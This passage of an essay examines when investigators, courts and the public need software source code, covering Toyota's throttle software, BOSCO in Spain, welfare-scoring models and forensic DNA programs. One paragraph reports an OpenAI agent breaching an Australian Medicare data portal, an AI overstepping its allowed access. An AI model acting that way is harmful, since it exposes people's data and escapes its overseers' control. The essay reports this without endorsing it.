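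The software team had extensive access to Toyota's code and engineers. The team's appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, describes four months of work in two Toyota-controlled offices, from mid-April to mid-August 2010. The team agreed not to take the code away and used computers that Toyota supplied, though it encrypted its own tools and intermediate results. Toyota's engineers met the team several times a day, passed questions to Japan overnight and flew in specialists on the throttle, brakes and cruise control. The team concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. It used three programs that search code for common mistakes, a model checker that explores a system's possible sequences of events, and simulations of the throttle functions.

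NASA looked for a fault that could open the throttle without the driver, get past the backup systems and leave no error code. It searched more than 280,000 lines of code and found no way for one to occur. It added that this did not prove such a fault was impossible, and that no reasonable amount of testing could show that software this complex was free of errors.

The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, described the findings less carefully than NASA's lead engineer did. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes LaHood: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The engineer, quoted in the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, had said only that NASA found no evidence of such a cause.

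Two years later, a jury in Oklahoma heard a very different account of the same software in *Bookout v. Toyota*. In 2007, a 76-year-old woman had left a freeway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. She was badly hurt and her passenger died. Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) notes that the car had no recorder that could show what she had done.

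The plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in the small computers inside other machines. The Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) reproduces a post in which he describes leading a team of seven from January 2012 and writing a report of more than 800 pages. The team read the code in a secure room in Maryland. Guards stopped anyone from carrying paper in or out or wearing a belt or a watch, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that had long criticised Toyota. Accounts of the work's length range from 15 months to more than 20. Barr's testimony slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, give about 18 months.

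Barr told the jury that the software was defective and could make the car accelerate. The engine computer ran 24 small programs, called tasks, which took turns on the processor. It used one bit of memory per task to track which were running, and a stray error that changed a task's bit would stop that task. One task, called Task X in court, calculated how far to open the throttle from the position of the pedal. If Task X stopped, another task would keep the throttle at its last position, even if the driver lifted their foot off the accelerator. In one vehicle test, with the cruise control set to 68 mph, stopping the task made the car accelerate past 90 mph, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds.

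### Why the two reviews disagreed

The reviewers' findings differed partly because they did not have the same material. The engine computer had a second chip that monitored the main one. NASA never received that chip's source code, and Toyota had no copy because a supplier had written it. Barr obtained the code and concluded that the chip could not reliably detect the death of Task X.

NASA had also relied on what Toyota told it. According to Barr, NASA believed that the main processor's memory had hardware to detect and correct errors, but it had none. Toyota had put the peak use of the stack, a region of memory for temporary work, at 41%. Barr calculated 94%, without counting some functions that call themselves and can use more. If a stack overflows, it can overwrite whatever is stored next to it, which in this car included the data that kept track of the tasks. Barr was a witness for one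 side, but another engineer with the code could check these claims, and Barr testified that Toyota's expert had not rebutted his analysis of the stack.

Some of the apparent disagreement between NASA and Barr comes from how many rules each checked. NASA checked the code against 35 of the rules in MISRA-C, a set of programming rules for the car industry, and counted more than 7,000 breaches. Barr checked it against all of them and counted more than 80,000. A breach makes errors more likely but doesn't prove that the code contains one.

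NASA and Barr were also answering different questions. NASA was looking for a fault that it could demonstrate and connect to drivers' complaints. It expressly excluded whether Toyota had followed proper standards and procedures for managing hazards. Barr had to help a jury decide whether a software fault had more likely than not caused one crash, and whether Toyota had been careless. A reader could accept every technical finding in both reviews and still consider each conclusion a reasonable answer to its question.

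Neither NASA nor Barr had a record of the software's state before any crash. NASA noted that no method existed for capturing it, in the car or afterwards. Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car wiped the evidence, and said that Toyota should have logged the errors. He inferred the cause from the remaining evidence. Inspectors had found no mechanical problem, photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, a witness described an alert driver using the brakes, and the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed.

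An engineer writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) studied the testimony and the slides and found this theory "not credible" because of a safeguard in the monitoring chip. If Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the chip would detect the mismatch after about a fifth of a second and return the throttle to idle. About three seconds later, it would stall the engine. Barr's explanation therefore works only if the driver already had her foot on the brake when the task died and never fully lifted it afterwards. Barr thought this likely, since many people who pump their brakes do not let the pedal all the way up. His critic had not seen the source code and later worked for several carmakers, but the objection depends on what the driver's foot was doing rather than on the code, and a cheap recorder could have settled that.

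The jury found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard" and awarded $1.5 million to each victim, according to a post by Barr on Benjaminson's blog (2014). Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

In this case the code was most useful for answering the third question. Without it, nobody outside Toyota and its suppliers could have known that the safeguards ran in the same task as the function they guarded, or that the monitoring chip had gone unreviewed. The code also showed that a software fault could cause this kind of acceleration, a possible answer to the second question, but it could not show that the fault occurred on that off-ramp.

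Secrecy also made both reviews hard to check. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. Barr's long report remained under court restrictions. Engineers who want to decide which review is right still have to work from redacted appendices, slides and a transcript.

### When the maker has the only record

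In recent accidents, investigators have more often lacked notice of the accident, or its logs, than the source code. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

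The Australian authorities could not ask OpenAI any of the three questions for about three months because they did not know about the incident. Disclosing source code would not have changed that. Once they knew, the most useful evidence would have been the record of what the agent was told to do, what commands it issued and what the portal sent back. The portal's operator may hold part of that record, but organisations often delete access logs after a set period, so evidence can be lost before a late warning arrives.

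A lawsuit against Tesla shows what can happen when only the manufacturer has a crash log. In April 2019, a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent video and sensor data to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. For years Tesla said it could not find the data. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered traces of it from the car's computer, and Tesla located the data on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

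A duty to report does not guarantee a full report. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but left out the dragging. It later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. Cruise's own video showed the dragging, which no one could have discovered from the source code alone.

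### A flight recorder for machines

To help investigators find the causes of crashes, aviation regulators have for decades required recorders that survive a crash and can be read afterward. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, data from these recorders showed that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a robotics researcher, and Marina Jirotka, who studies responsible innovation, proposed similar recorders for robots and other autonomous systems. Each would continuously store what the machine sensed and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why it caused an accident. They called the recorder "ethical" because they thought it would be unethical to put such machines among people without one.

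Winfield also led the work on IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on transparency from the engineers' association IEEE. It sets out levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the wider public, bodies that certify safety, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A designer can aim for a high level for investigators and a low one for the public, and an assessor can check whether the system meets them. For users, the levels range from a plain manual to a machine that can explain its behaviour as it acts. For investigators, they mainly concern recording, and the higher levels cover the system's decisions and the reasons for them as well as its movements.

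The Tempe table is close to what such a recorder should produce. If investigators had a record like that after every accident and could compel the maker to explain it, would they still need the source code?

The answer to the first question is that they hardly ever would. The second is harder, because someone has to decide in advance what to record. Uber's system stored its labels and predicted paths in detail because its engineers needed them to improve an experimental car. The maker of a finished product has less reason to keep so much, and recording every sensor at full quality takes a lot of storage. Nobody at Toyota seems to have thought it worth logging when a software task stopped running. A recorder captures the failures its designers imagined and whatever else they happened to include, but the worst accidents often come from failures they did not imagine.

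A software failure can also disable the log that should record it. According to Barr, most of the Camry's error codes depended on Task X, so if that task died, the software could not log the failure. Investigators who found no error codes might wrongly conclude that nothing had failed. They could discover their mistake only by learning how the codes were generated, and the source code is the best evidence of that. This risk is also a reason to put the recorder on separate hardware, as aircraft makers do, and to keep a copy of the log where the maker cannot delete it. Even with separate hardware, a maker determined to cheat could send the recorder false data. Volkswagen, for example, cheated on emissions tests by programming its diesel cars to behave differently when they detected one.

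Compelled cooperation has a similar weakness, since an investigator who depends on the maker's explanations needs some way to check them. NASA asked Toyota good questions and received answers within a day or so. If Barr is right, some of those answers were wrong, and nobody outside the company found out until the plaintiffs' engineers had spent months examining the code. Toyota's engineers may well have believed their own figure for stack use, but by Barr's account they had missed about 350 functions when they calculated it.

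For accidents, the second premise is too strong. The NTSB explained most of what mattered in Tempe without code, and in the Australian and Florida cases code would have been less useful than a prompt warning and a copy of the log. Code is most useful when the log lacks the relevant data or the maker's account is in dispute, and whoever reads it then needs enough time and independence to contradict the maker. The code does not have to be published. Barr read Toyota's under a confidentiality agreement, with a guard at the door, and still found things that NASA had missed. He got access because the people suing Toyota could ask a judge to order it, a power that safety regulators do not always use and that a person without a lawsuit does not have.

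## Government decisions: is the code the rule?

When a government uses a program to decide who gets a benefit, there is an argument for disclosure that doesn't depend on a lawsuit, or even on anything having gone wrong:

1. The law must be public.
2. A program that decides who gets a benefit is the rule that the state actually applies.
3. Therefore the program must be public.

If this argument is right, it supports publishing the code in full. An accident investigation may need only one competent person to read the code, but everyone bound by a law should be able to read that law.

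### Is the program a rule?

Hardly anyone disputes that law must be public. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who judges his subjects by a legal code he has written but keeps secret. Fuller thought that such a king had failed to make law at all. The EU Court of Justice applied the principle to technical documents in March 2024. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, it overturned the European Commission's refusal to release four standards, mostly on toy safety, that a private body had written and sold. EU law presumes that products meeting such standards are lawful, so the court treated the standards as part of the law.

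The principle has limits, though. Tax authorities publish the tax rates but not how they choose which returns to audit, and taxpayers can still work out what they owe. The argument is therefore stronger for programs that decide what people are entitled to than for programs that only select people for a check.

The claim that the program is the rule is more controversial. The Spanish law professor Andrés Boix Palop defended it in *Los algoritmos son reglamentos* ("algorithms are regulations", 2020), arguing that the programs administrations use to make decisions function as regulations and should come with the same guarantees. The obvious reply is that the statute remains the rule. If a clerk misreads an income limit, the limit hasn't changed, and an appeal can correct the mistake. On this view, the same is true when a program applies the limit incorrectly, even though it works much faster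 than a clerk.

But a clerk's mistake affects only that clerk's cases, while a program repeats its mistake in every case of the same kind. Programmers also have to settle points that the statute leaves open. For the heating allowance, they have to decide whether the limit applies to last month's income or last year's average, and what happens if the tax office has no record of the applicant. A person who reads only the statute cannot know what the programmers chose.

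On points like these, the program is the rule, at least until someone challenges it. But the agency could publish the same choices in plain language and keep the code secret. Whether the law should require disclosure of the code then depends on how far outsiders can rely on the agency's description. Spain's courts spent years on almost the same question.

### BOSCO

The *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for people at risk of energy poverty. The fullest account of the dispute over it is the Spanish Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). Under the rules it describes, "vulnerable" consumers get 35% off and "severely vulnerable" ones get 50%. The income limit depends on household size and can rise for single parents, disabled people and victims of gender violence, among others. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever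 their income.

People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program belonging to the energy ministry. BOSCO checks the details against state databases and reports whether the applicant meets the requirements. The company must follow the result. A refusal comes without reasons unless BOSCO was unable to make the check, and the applicant has no other way to get them. She can only complain to the consumer services.

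In September 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that explained how it worked. When the ministry did not reply, Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected intellectual property. The ministry handed over a functional analysis describing what the program does and test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant.

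Civio found that BOSCO was refusing the discount to widows who qualified for it and demanding a form of consent from large families that the rules did not require. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, although the government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the complicated application process, the faulty software and the lack of reasons for refusals. In September 2026, CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico* reported that more than half of the households entitled to the discount still did not receive it. Source code could explain only part of that shortfall, since it contains nothing about people who never apply.

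Civio found both errors without the code, which is evidence that outsiders can check a program without it. But Civio could not tell whether there were other errors, and wanted the code to find out.

### The refusals

A central administrative court rejected Civio's claim in December 2021. It held that a public body made the decision, not a computer program, and that anyone who disagreed with a refusal could appeal. The judge also thought the functional analysis and test cases showed that BOSCO worked correctly, and saw no basis for the errors Civio alleged. In April 2024 the Audiencia Nacional, a higher court, upheld the ruling. It reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool, and that a decision is lawful if it complies with the law, whatever tool an official used to reach it.

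The administrative lawyer Alejandro Huergo Lora defended these rulings in an essay that year. He argued that BOSCO makes no predictions and only applies rules that anyone can read, so a refused applicant can compare her own circumstances with the rules. A determined widow who knows the rules and has her pension papers can show that she qualifies without finding the faulty line of code, but his argument is much weaker for all the widows who assumed that the computer was right.

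When the case reached the Supreme Court, one of the state's two main grounds for secrecy was intellectual property. Its lawyers said that BOSCO was a computer program protected by copyright, and that the requirements for the discount were in the statute and the decree rather than in the software.

The other was security. The official who ran the ministry's computer systems had told the lower court that attackers could search the code for flaws that nobody else knew about. They might then reach databases recording people's income, disabilities or experience of gender violence. He also warned that they could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state cybersecurity body, reported that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

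### How the Supreme Court weighed the case

On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code, but it rejected the argument that the code is the rule. Spanish law excludes legislation and official decisions from copyright. Civio had argued that this exception covered BOSCO because the program translated the rules into a formula and used it to decide cases. The judges agreed with the state that BOSCO is neither a regulation nor an administrative decision. Civio had accepted at the hearing that copyright applied.

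Civio won because Spain's Supreme Court treated the code as public information under the country's transparency act. The act allows secrecy only where it is justified and proportionate, so the judges had to weigh the interests secrecy protected against the benefits of access.

The judges gave the state's copyright little weight. Copyright exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment, but the administration had created BOSCO itself because the law required it to, and was not competing in a market. They thought the state could easily reduce any risk of misuse by attaching conditions to access. It might forbid Civio to circulate the code or use it for other purposes, warn it of its liability, or have it sign a confidentiality agreement. This reasoning would be much weaker for software that an agency had bought from a private vendor, which might have trade secrets to protect.

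The judges accepted the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried some security risk. But the risk the Cryptologic Centre had described was common to all software. If that were enough to refuse access, no one could obtain a public program's code, and the legislature had not made security an absolute exception. The lower courts had also failed to weigh the risk against the benefits of access. The code contained no personal data, and outside scrutiny might improve its security by exposing flaws early. The judges noted that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, even though that program also handled sensitive information.

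The judges weighed these risks against the interests of a vulnerable group, who were getting unexplained decisions from a program that could repeat one error many times. They did not think the ministry's functional explanation was enough, because without the code nobody could check exactly whether BOSCO's instructions matched the legal requirements. They added that Spain had no independent authority to make sure such programs worked properly. Citizens therefore needed access to the code to scrutinise BOSCO without going to court.

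That last point makes the case for disclosure depend partly on Spain's institutions. Civio's claim would have been weaker if an expert body had had the code, staff to test it and the power to order corrections. The suggested conditions also set the judgment far apart from the argument about secret law, because a state could hardly give one foundation a copy of a statute and forbid it to show anyone else. The Court's order gives Civio access but leaves open whether everyone else may read the code.

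### After the judgment

Civio (2025) called the ruling a giant step towards algorithmic transparency. But according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, the government had still not handed over the code by the end of 2025, and enforcing the judgment became one of the foundation's goals for 2026. Civio's page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, lists no events after the ruling. The case files published there include the functional analysis and the test cases, but not the code.

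Such delays are common in Spain. Between 2015 and March 2025, Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that the central government had not obeyed and 942 that regional and local bodies had not obeyed. Digital Freedom Fund's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* describes a €25,000 grant for Civio to document how agencies resist the BOSCO precedent and to prepare new requests. Civio's targets include algorithms used in social security and the public employment services.

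Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, reads the judgment as consolidating algorithmic transparency where social rights and vulnerable people are at stake. Susana de la Sierra, in El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, welcomes it as a guide but describes the legal framework behind it as imperfect. She stresses that the judges reviewed a refusal to release information, not a refusal to grant anyone the discount. BOSCO's result only prepares the final decision, which a private company makes when it applies the discount to a bill or doesn't. A widow wrongly refused the discount must therefore use consumer law, and the judgment doesn't make that any easier.

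It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to systems that learn from data. The judges wanted Civio to compare the program's instructions with the legal requirements, which is possible because people wrote both. Juan Pedro Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the ruling, has since argued in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* that authorities can supervise machine-learning systems effectively only if they have a complete record of how the systems were developed and who was responsible at each stage.

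### An explanation instead of the code

Six months before the BOSCO judgment, the EU Court of Justice decided a case that seems to point the other way. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". She invoked this right, and the dispute over what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her reached the Court.

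In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Sending her an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that the firm could tell her how different data would have changed the result. In the earlier lender example, a refused applicant would learn little from the formula and much more from hearing that she would have got the loan with an income above 3, or with her present income in the other postcode.

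The firm also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that a company making such a claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from her right of access.

The two rulings are compatible because the cases raised different questions. The Austrian woman wanted to understand and contest one decision about herself, and data protection law gave her a right to an explanation. Civio wanted to know whether a public program followed the law in every case, and relied on the public's right to information held by the state. An explanation to one widow would not have shown whether BOSCO also handled other groups' cases wrongly, and most widows could not have used the code. The Spanish judges noted that the GDPR's right to an explanation is not a right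 to source code, though it doesn't rule out access either.

A refused applicant for the *bono social* may be able to claim an explanation as well. In November 2024 the Spanish data protection agency found that BOSCO makes automated decisions as the GDPR defines them. But an explanation is only useful if it is true. The organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation, so someone with access to the system has to be able to check it.

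### What happened when others asked for code

New York City considered a much broader rule than the one Civio won. In August 2017, council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have required agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. Agencies would also have had to let the public submit data to see what results the algorithms produced. After objections about security and vendors' proprietary software, the council dropped both requirements and passed Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up a task force to recommend policies instead.

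The task force reported in November 2019. Some of its members complained that the city had never given them a full list of the automated systems it used, so they had to write recommendations about programs they couldn't identify. The city later appointed an official to oversee algorithms, and since 2022 a local law has required agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. New Yorkers now have something like the list of programs that the task force couldn't get, though Vacca had wanted more.

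French law has gone further, and since 2016 has expressly included source code among the administrative documents that people can request. That year the tax authority published the code that calculates income tax, which is about as close as a program can come to being the rule. But Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko reported in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) that the authority had withheld part of the program for security reasons. Outsiders could not reproduce the calculation for every household from the published part alone.

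La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, used its right of access to investigate CNAF, the national family benefits agency. The agency gives each household a score between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose whom to check for overpayments. The scoring covers households containing more than 32 million people, nearly half the population. In November 2023 the group published the code of two versions of the scoring model, used between 2010 and 2018. The model was simple enough for its weights to appear in the code, so the group could calculate scores for imaginary families.

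The code showed that a low income, unemployment, a home in a poor neighbourhood and high rent relative to income all raised the score, as did combining work with the allowance for disabled adults. CNAF refused to release the version then in use, saying that disclosure would help fraudsters. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring as discriminatory. The code gave them precise evidence of what the agency had counted against people, but not of how many innocent families the checks had harmed.

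Journalists obtained even more in Rotterdam, where the city had used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* published their investigation in March 2023. The city had given them the source code but at first refused to release the trained model, which they needed to calculate any scores. They eventually obtained the model and the training data, which covered 12,707 people.

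The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' subjective judgments. By running it, the journalists learned two things that nobody could have learned from the code alone. They changed one characteristic of an invented person at a time and found that being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could each raise the score. They also found that the model was not very good at identifying the people it was meant to find.

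But Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's audit office, which had inside access, warned that it might produce biased results. The journalists later gave the public a far more detailed account of what was wrong. Both the French and the Dutch systems selected people for investigation rather than deciding what they were owed, so the case for opening them rests less on the objection to secret law than on the harm of being singled out unfairly.

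### Records instead of code

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 public records requests in 23 states to test what US agencies could disclose about six kinds of predictive program. Agencies used these programs for purposes such as policing, bail decisions and child protection. Only one jurisdiction provided both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it had been developed.

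Vendors' claims of secrecy were part of the problem, but many agencies also had little to disclose. They had bought or borrowed a program without requesting or recording the reasons for its design. A law requiring agencies to release documents doesn't help if the documents don't exist, as Citron had found when she asked Colorado about CBMS.

Brauneis and Goodman therefore want agencies to create better records and publish them. These should cover:

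- what the program is supposed to predict, and how officials will use the prediction
- what data was available, and what the developers deliberately left out
- which factors the program uses, and by what method it combines them
- the main policy choices, such as how many false alarms the agency will accept to catch one more real case
- the results of validation studies and audits
- an explanation of the algorithm and its output in ordinary language.

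They argue that the public can usually judge a program from records like these, without its source code. For example, a model can rank families by risk, but someone has to decide how high a score should trigger a visit from a social worker. The code may not include that number, and even if it does, it doesn't include the reasons for this policy choice.

The BOSCO case partly supports them. The functional analysis and the test cases were records of roughly this kind, and Civio found the program's errors from these alone. But the first court concluded from the same two documents that the program worked. Records show what an agency meant to build, or believes it has built, so someone has to run or read the program to find out whether it differs from its description.

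For a program like BOSCO, which applies fixed rules and belongs to the state, an agency could publish both the records and the code with little harm to anyone's business. Most of the programs that Brauneis and Goodman asked about were harder cases, because outside suppliers had developed them. They advise agencies to write contracts that require the supplier to create the necessary records and let the public see them. An agency can insist on that before it signs, but has much less leverage once it depends on the software.

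## Courts: the right to examine a machine's evidence

A public records law lets anyone ask how the government's software works. A criminal defendant has a stronger claim to know, because the state is using the software's output to convict him. A prosecutor may rely on software to show that a driver was drunk, or that a suspect's DNA was on a gun. The defence could ask a human witness what she saw and why she was sure, but it can't cross-examine a program. The expert who presents the program's results can answer questions, but she may know only that it usually works, or she may have written it and want it to succeed.

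Judges also need information about the machine, because in the US they decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In some state courts, judges apply the *Frye* test and consider whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method. Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert*, under which the judge also considers whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether other scientists have reviewed it. Neither test mentions source code, so defendants have had to persuade judges case by case that it matters.

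### The breath tester

In the 2000s New Jersey began replacing its breathalysers with the Alcotest 7110, a computerised device made by Draeger. Driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% is an offence there in itself, so a printout from the device can be enough to convict. Twenty drivers challenged their results, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided the case in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008).

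Draeger at first refused to disclose the code on any terms. A retired judge heard four months of evidence without the code and found the device reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the Supreme Court ordered an independent software firm to review the code. The two sides couldn't agree on a firm, so each hired its own. The firms reached different conclusions, and the judge heard ten more days of testimony, mostly about four features of the software.

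| Feature | How it came to light | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow: too little memory for the readings from a third breath | Draeger's own expert found it | ordered a correction and a recalculation of affected results |
| Upward adjustment for ageing fuel cells | Draeger's programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony | accepted it, but required recalibration twice a year |
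| Averaging that gives later measurements more weight | the code review | accepted it |
| Detection of catastrophic errors switched off | the code review | ordered the state to have it switched on |

Only the buffer overflow could produce a wrong result. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, and reports the lowest acceptable reading. If the readings from two breaths differ too much, the driver gives a third, which makes six readings, but the program had room for only four. The overflow corrupted the second fuel-cell reading, and if that was the lowest, the program reported the next lowest instead. A driver whose lowest reading was 0.079% might therefore get a result of 0.081%, just over the limit. But the printout showed all six readings correctly, so the state could work out the right result by hand.

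The defence's expert also reported thousands of programming errors, which the judges dismissed as matters of style or theory. Both reviewers had missed the fuel-cell adjustment, which could raise a reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two methods. That undercut Draeger's claim that the device took two independent measurements. The judges still thought the adjustment was scientifically sound, partly because the device had accurately measured solutions of known strength.

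Another fault probably affected more drivers. The software allowed the readings to differ by twice as much as the court considered acceptable, so some people who should have had a third test never got one. A comparison of results from the old and new versions showed that third tests had almost disappeared. The judges barred the state from proving the offence with any two-breath result whose readings differed by more than the acceptable amount.

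The court-ordered review found one serious error in the code, which the maker's expert identified. Draeger's programmer then admitted the mistake and supplied a formula for correcting it. In 2013, lawyers for 20 drivers complained that the state had not revised the software as ordered, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). The court upheld the device anyway.

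### New York's DNA program

A clean DNA sample from one person is fairly easy to interpret. A swab from a gun may contain traces of several people, with some of the DNA missing and some of it contamination. Laboratories use programs to interpret such mixtures, a method called probabilistic genotyping. The programs report a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the laboratory's data:

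likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio of a million is strong evidence against the suspect, and a ratio below 1 is evidence in his favour. The program typically calculates a ratio for each of several locations on the DNA and multiplies them. If three locations give 10, 8 and 0.25, the combined ratio is 20. If the program leaves out the third location, the combined ratio becomes 80, and the evidence against the suspect looks four times as strong.

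In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City to give a defence team the source code for the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which the city's medical examiner had developed. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, found a function that removed a DNA location from the calculation, without notifying users, if certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The function did not appear in the published descriptions of FST or in the studies meant to validate it. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) quotes the conclusion that the flaw tended to "overestimate the likelihood of guilt".

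The judge later lifted the protective order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, so anyone could read the code. The medical examiner phased FST out, but prosecutors had already used it in thousands of cases. Most of those defendants never had an expert read the code. They depended on one defence team having the money and persistence to get it, and on a judge allowing that team's findings to be made public.

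### TrueAllele

TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, is a commercial program for the same kind of work. In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police recovered a revolver and a ski mask, and TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to DNA on both. The state's expert witness, Mark Perlin, had co-founded Cybergenetics and designed the program. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining him. The trial judge refused, noting that their expert could inspect the code in the prosecutor's office and take notes.

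In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision. They held that a defendant facing evidence from novel software of this kind must first show a particular need for its source code, design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs, and is then entitled to them under a protective order. A trial judge should consider what the defence's experts say, how specific the request is, whether an order can protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case.

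Eighteen courts had refused to let outsiders review TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called these decisions a "house of cards". Many relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling, which had accepted Perlin's testimony and two studies he had co-written. None of the courts had considered whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

Later that month, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, including the outside code libraries that the program used. According to Matthews (2022), it was the first federal case in which a judge ordered disclosure of the program's code. The digital rights group EFF noted that the protective order bars further disclosure, so the public will learn of a flaw only if it comes out in open court or the judge later lifts the restrictions, as happened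 with FST.

Other courts have since reached the opposite conclusion. In March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld TrueAllele's reliability in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026) and rejected the argument that the defence should have had the source code, National Law Review reports. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings admitting the program and nine appeals that it has won. The Third Circuit covers New Jersey, so defendants there may be able to get the code in state court but not in federal court.

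Anderson's lawyers acknowledged, however, that Cybergenetics had let defence experts review its code in earlier cases, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. The argument in *Pickett* was largely about the terms of such a review.

### Testing the program or reading it

Perlin thinks code review is the wrong way to judge a program. He said in Cybergenetics' *Pennsylvania court ruling denies source code discovery request* (2016) that scientists test software on real data and "do not read source code text".

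A judge wants to know how often the program wrongly links someone to a sample, and nobody can learn that by reading code. A laboratory can measure it by mixing DNA from known people, running the program and counting the mistakes. According to National Law Review, the government in *Anderson* pointed to 42 validation studies, and the court accepted a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000, compared with 2% to 6% for human analysts. Five unconnected programs had also produced a similar ratio.

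Testing can also find bugs. The judges in *Pickett* conceded that testing had first exposed the errors in STRmix, a rival DNA program that they had cited as a warning. According to Cybergenetics, prosecutors asked them to reconsider, arguing that testing had first exposed the errors in FST too. The makers of STRmix published a list of corrections to several briefs in the case, which they said had described their software inaccurately (STRmix, 2021).

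The main reply is that a low error rate applies only to samples like those tested. Murphy (2024) reports that scientific organisations doubt whether such programs can reliably interpret DNA from more than three people, although Cybergenetics says TrueAllele can handle any number. If most test samples had two contributors, the results are weak evidence about a swab with five. Two computer scientists warned the judges in *Pickett* that the program's output could also change abruptly between similar samples. The version of TrueAllele used in that case was newer than every validation study the state cited.

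A likelihood ratio is harder to check than a breath test. A technician can test the Alcotest with a solution containing exactly 0.10% alcohol and see whether it reports 0.10%. With DNA, she can check whether the program links the right people to a mixture, but not whether a ratio of 3 million should have been 200,000. No instrument can measure the true value, because the ratio depends on assumptions about how DNA samples behave. Checking whether the program's assumptions are correct requires examining how it calculates the ratio.

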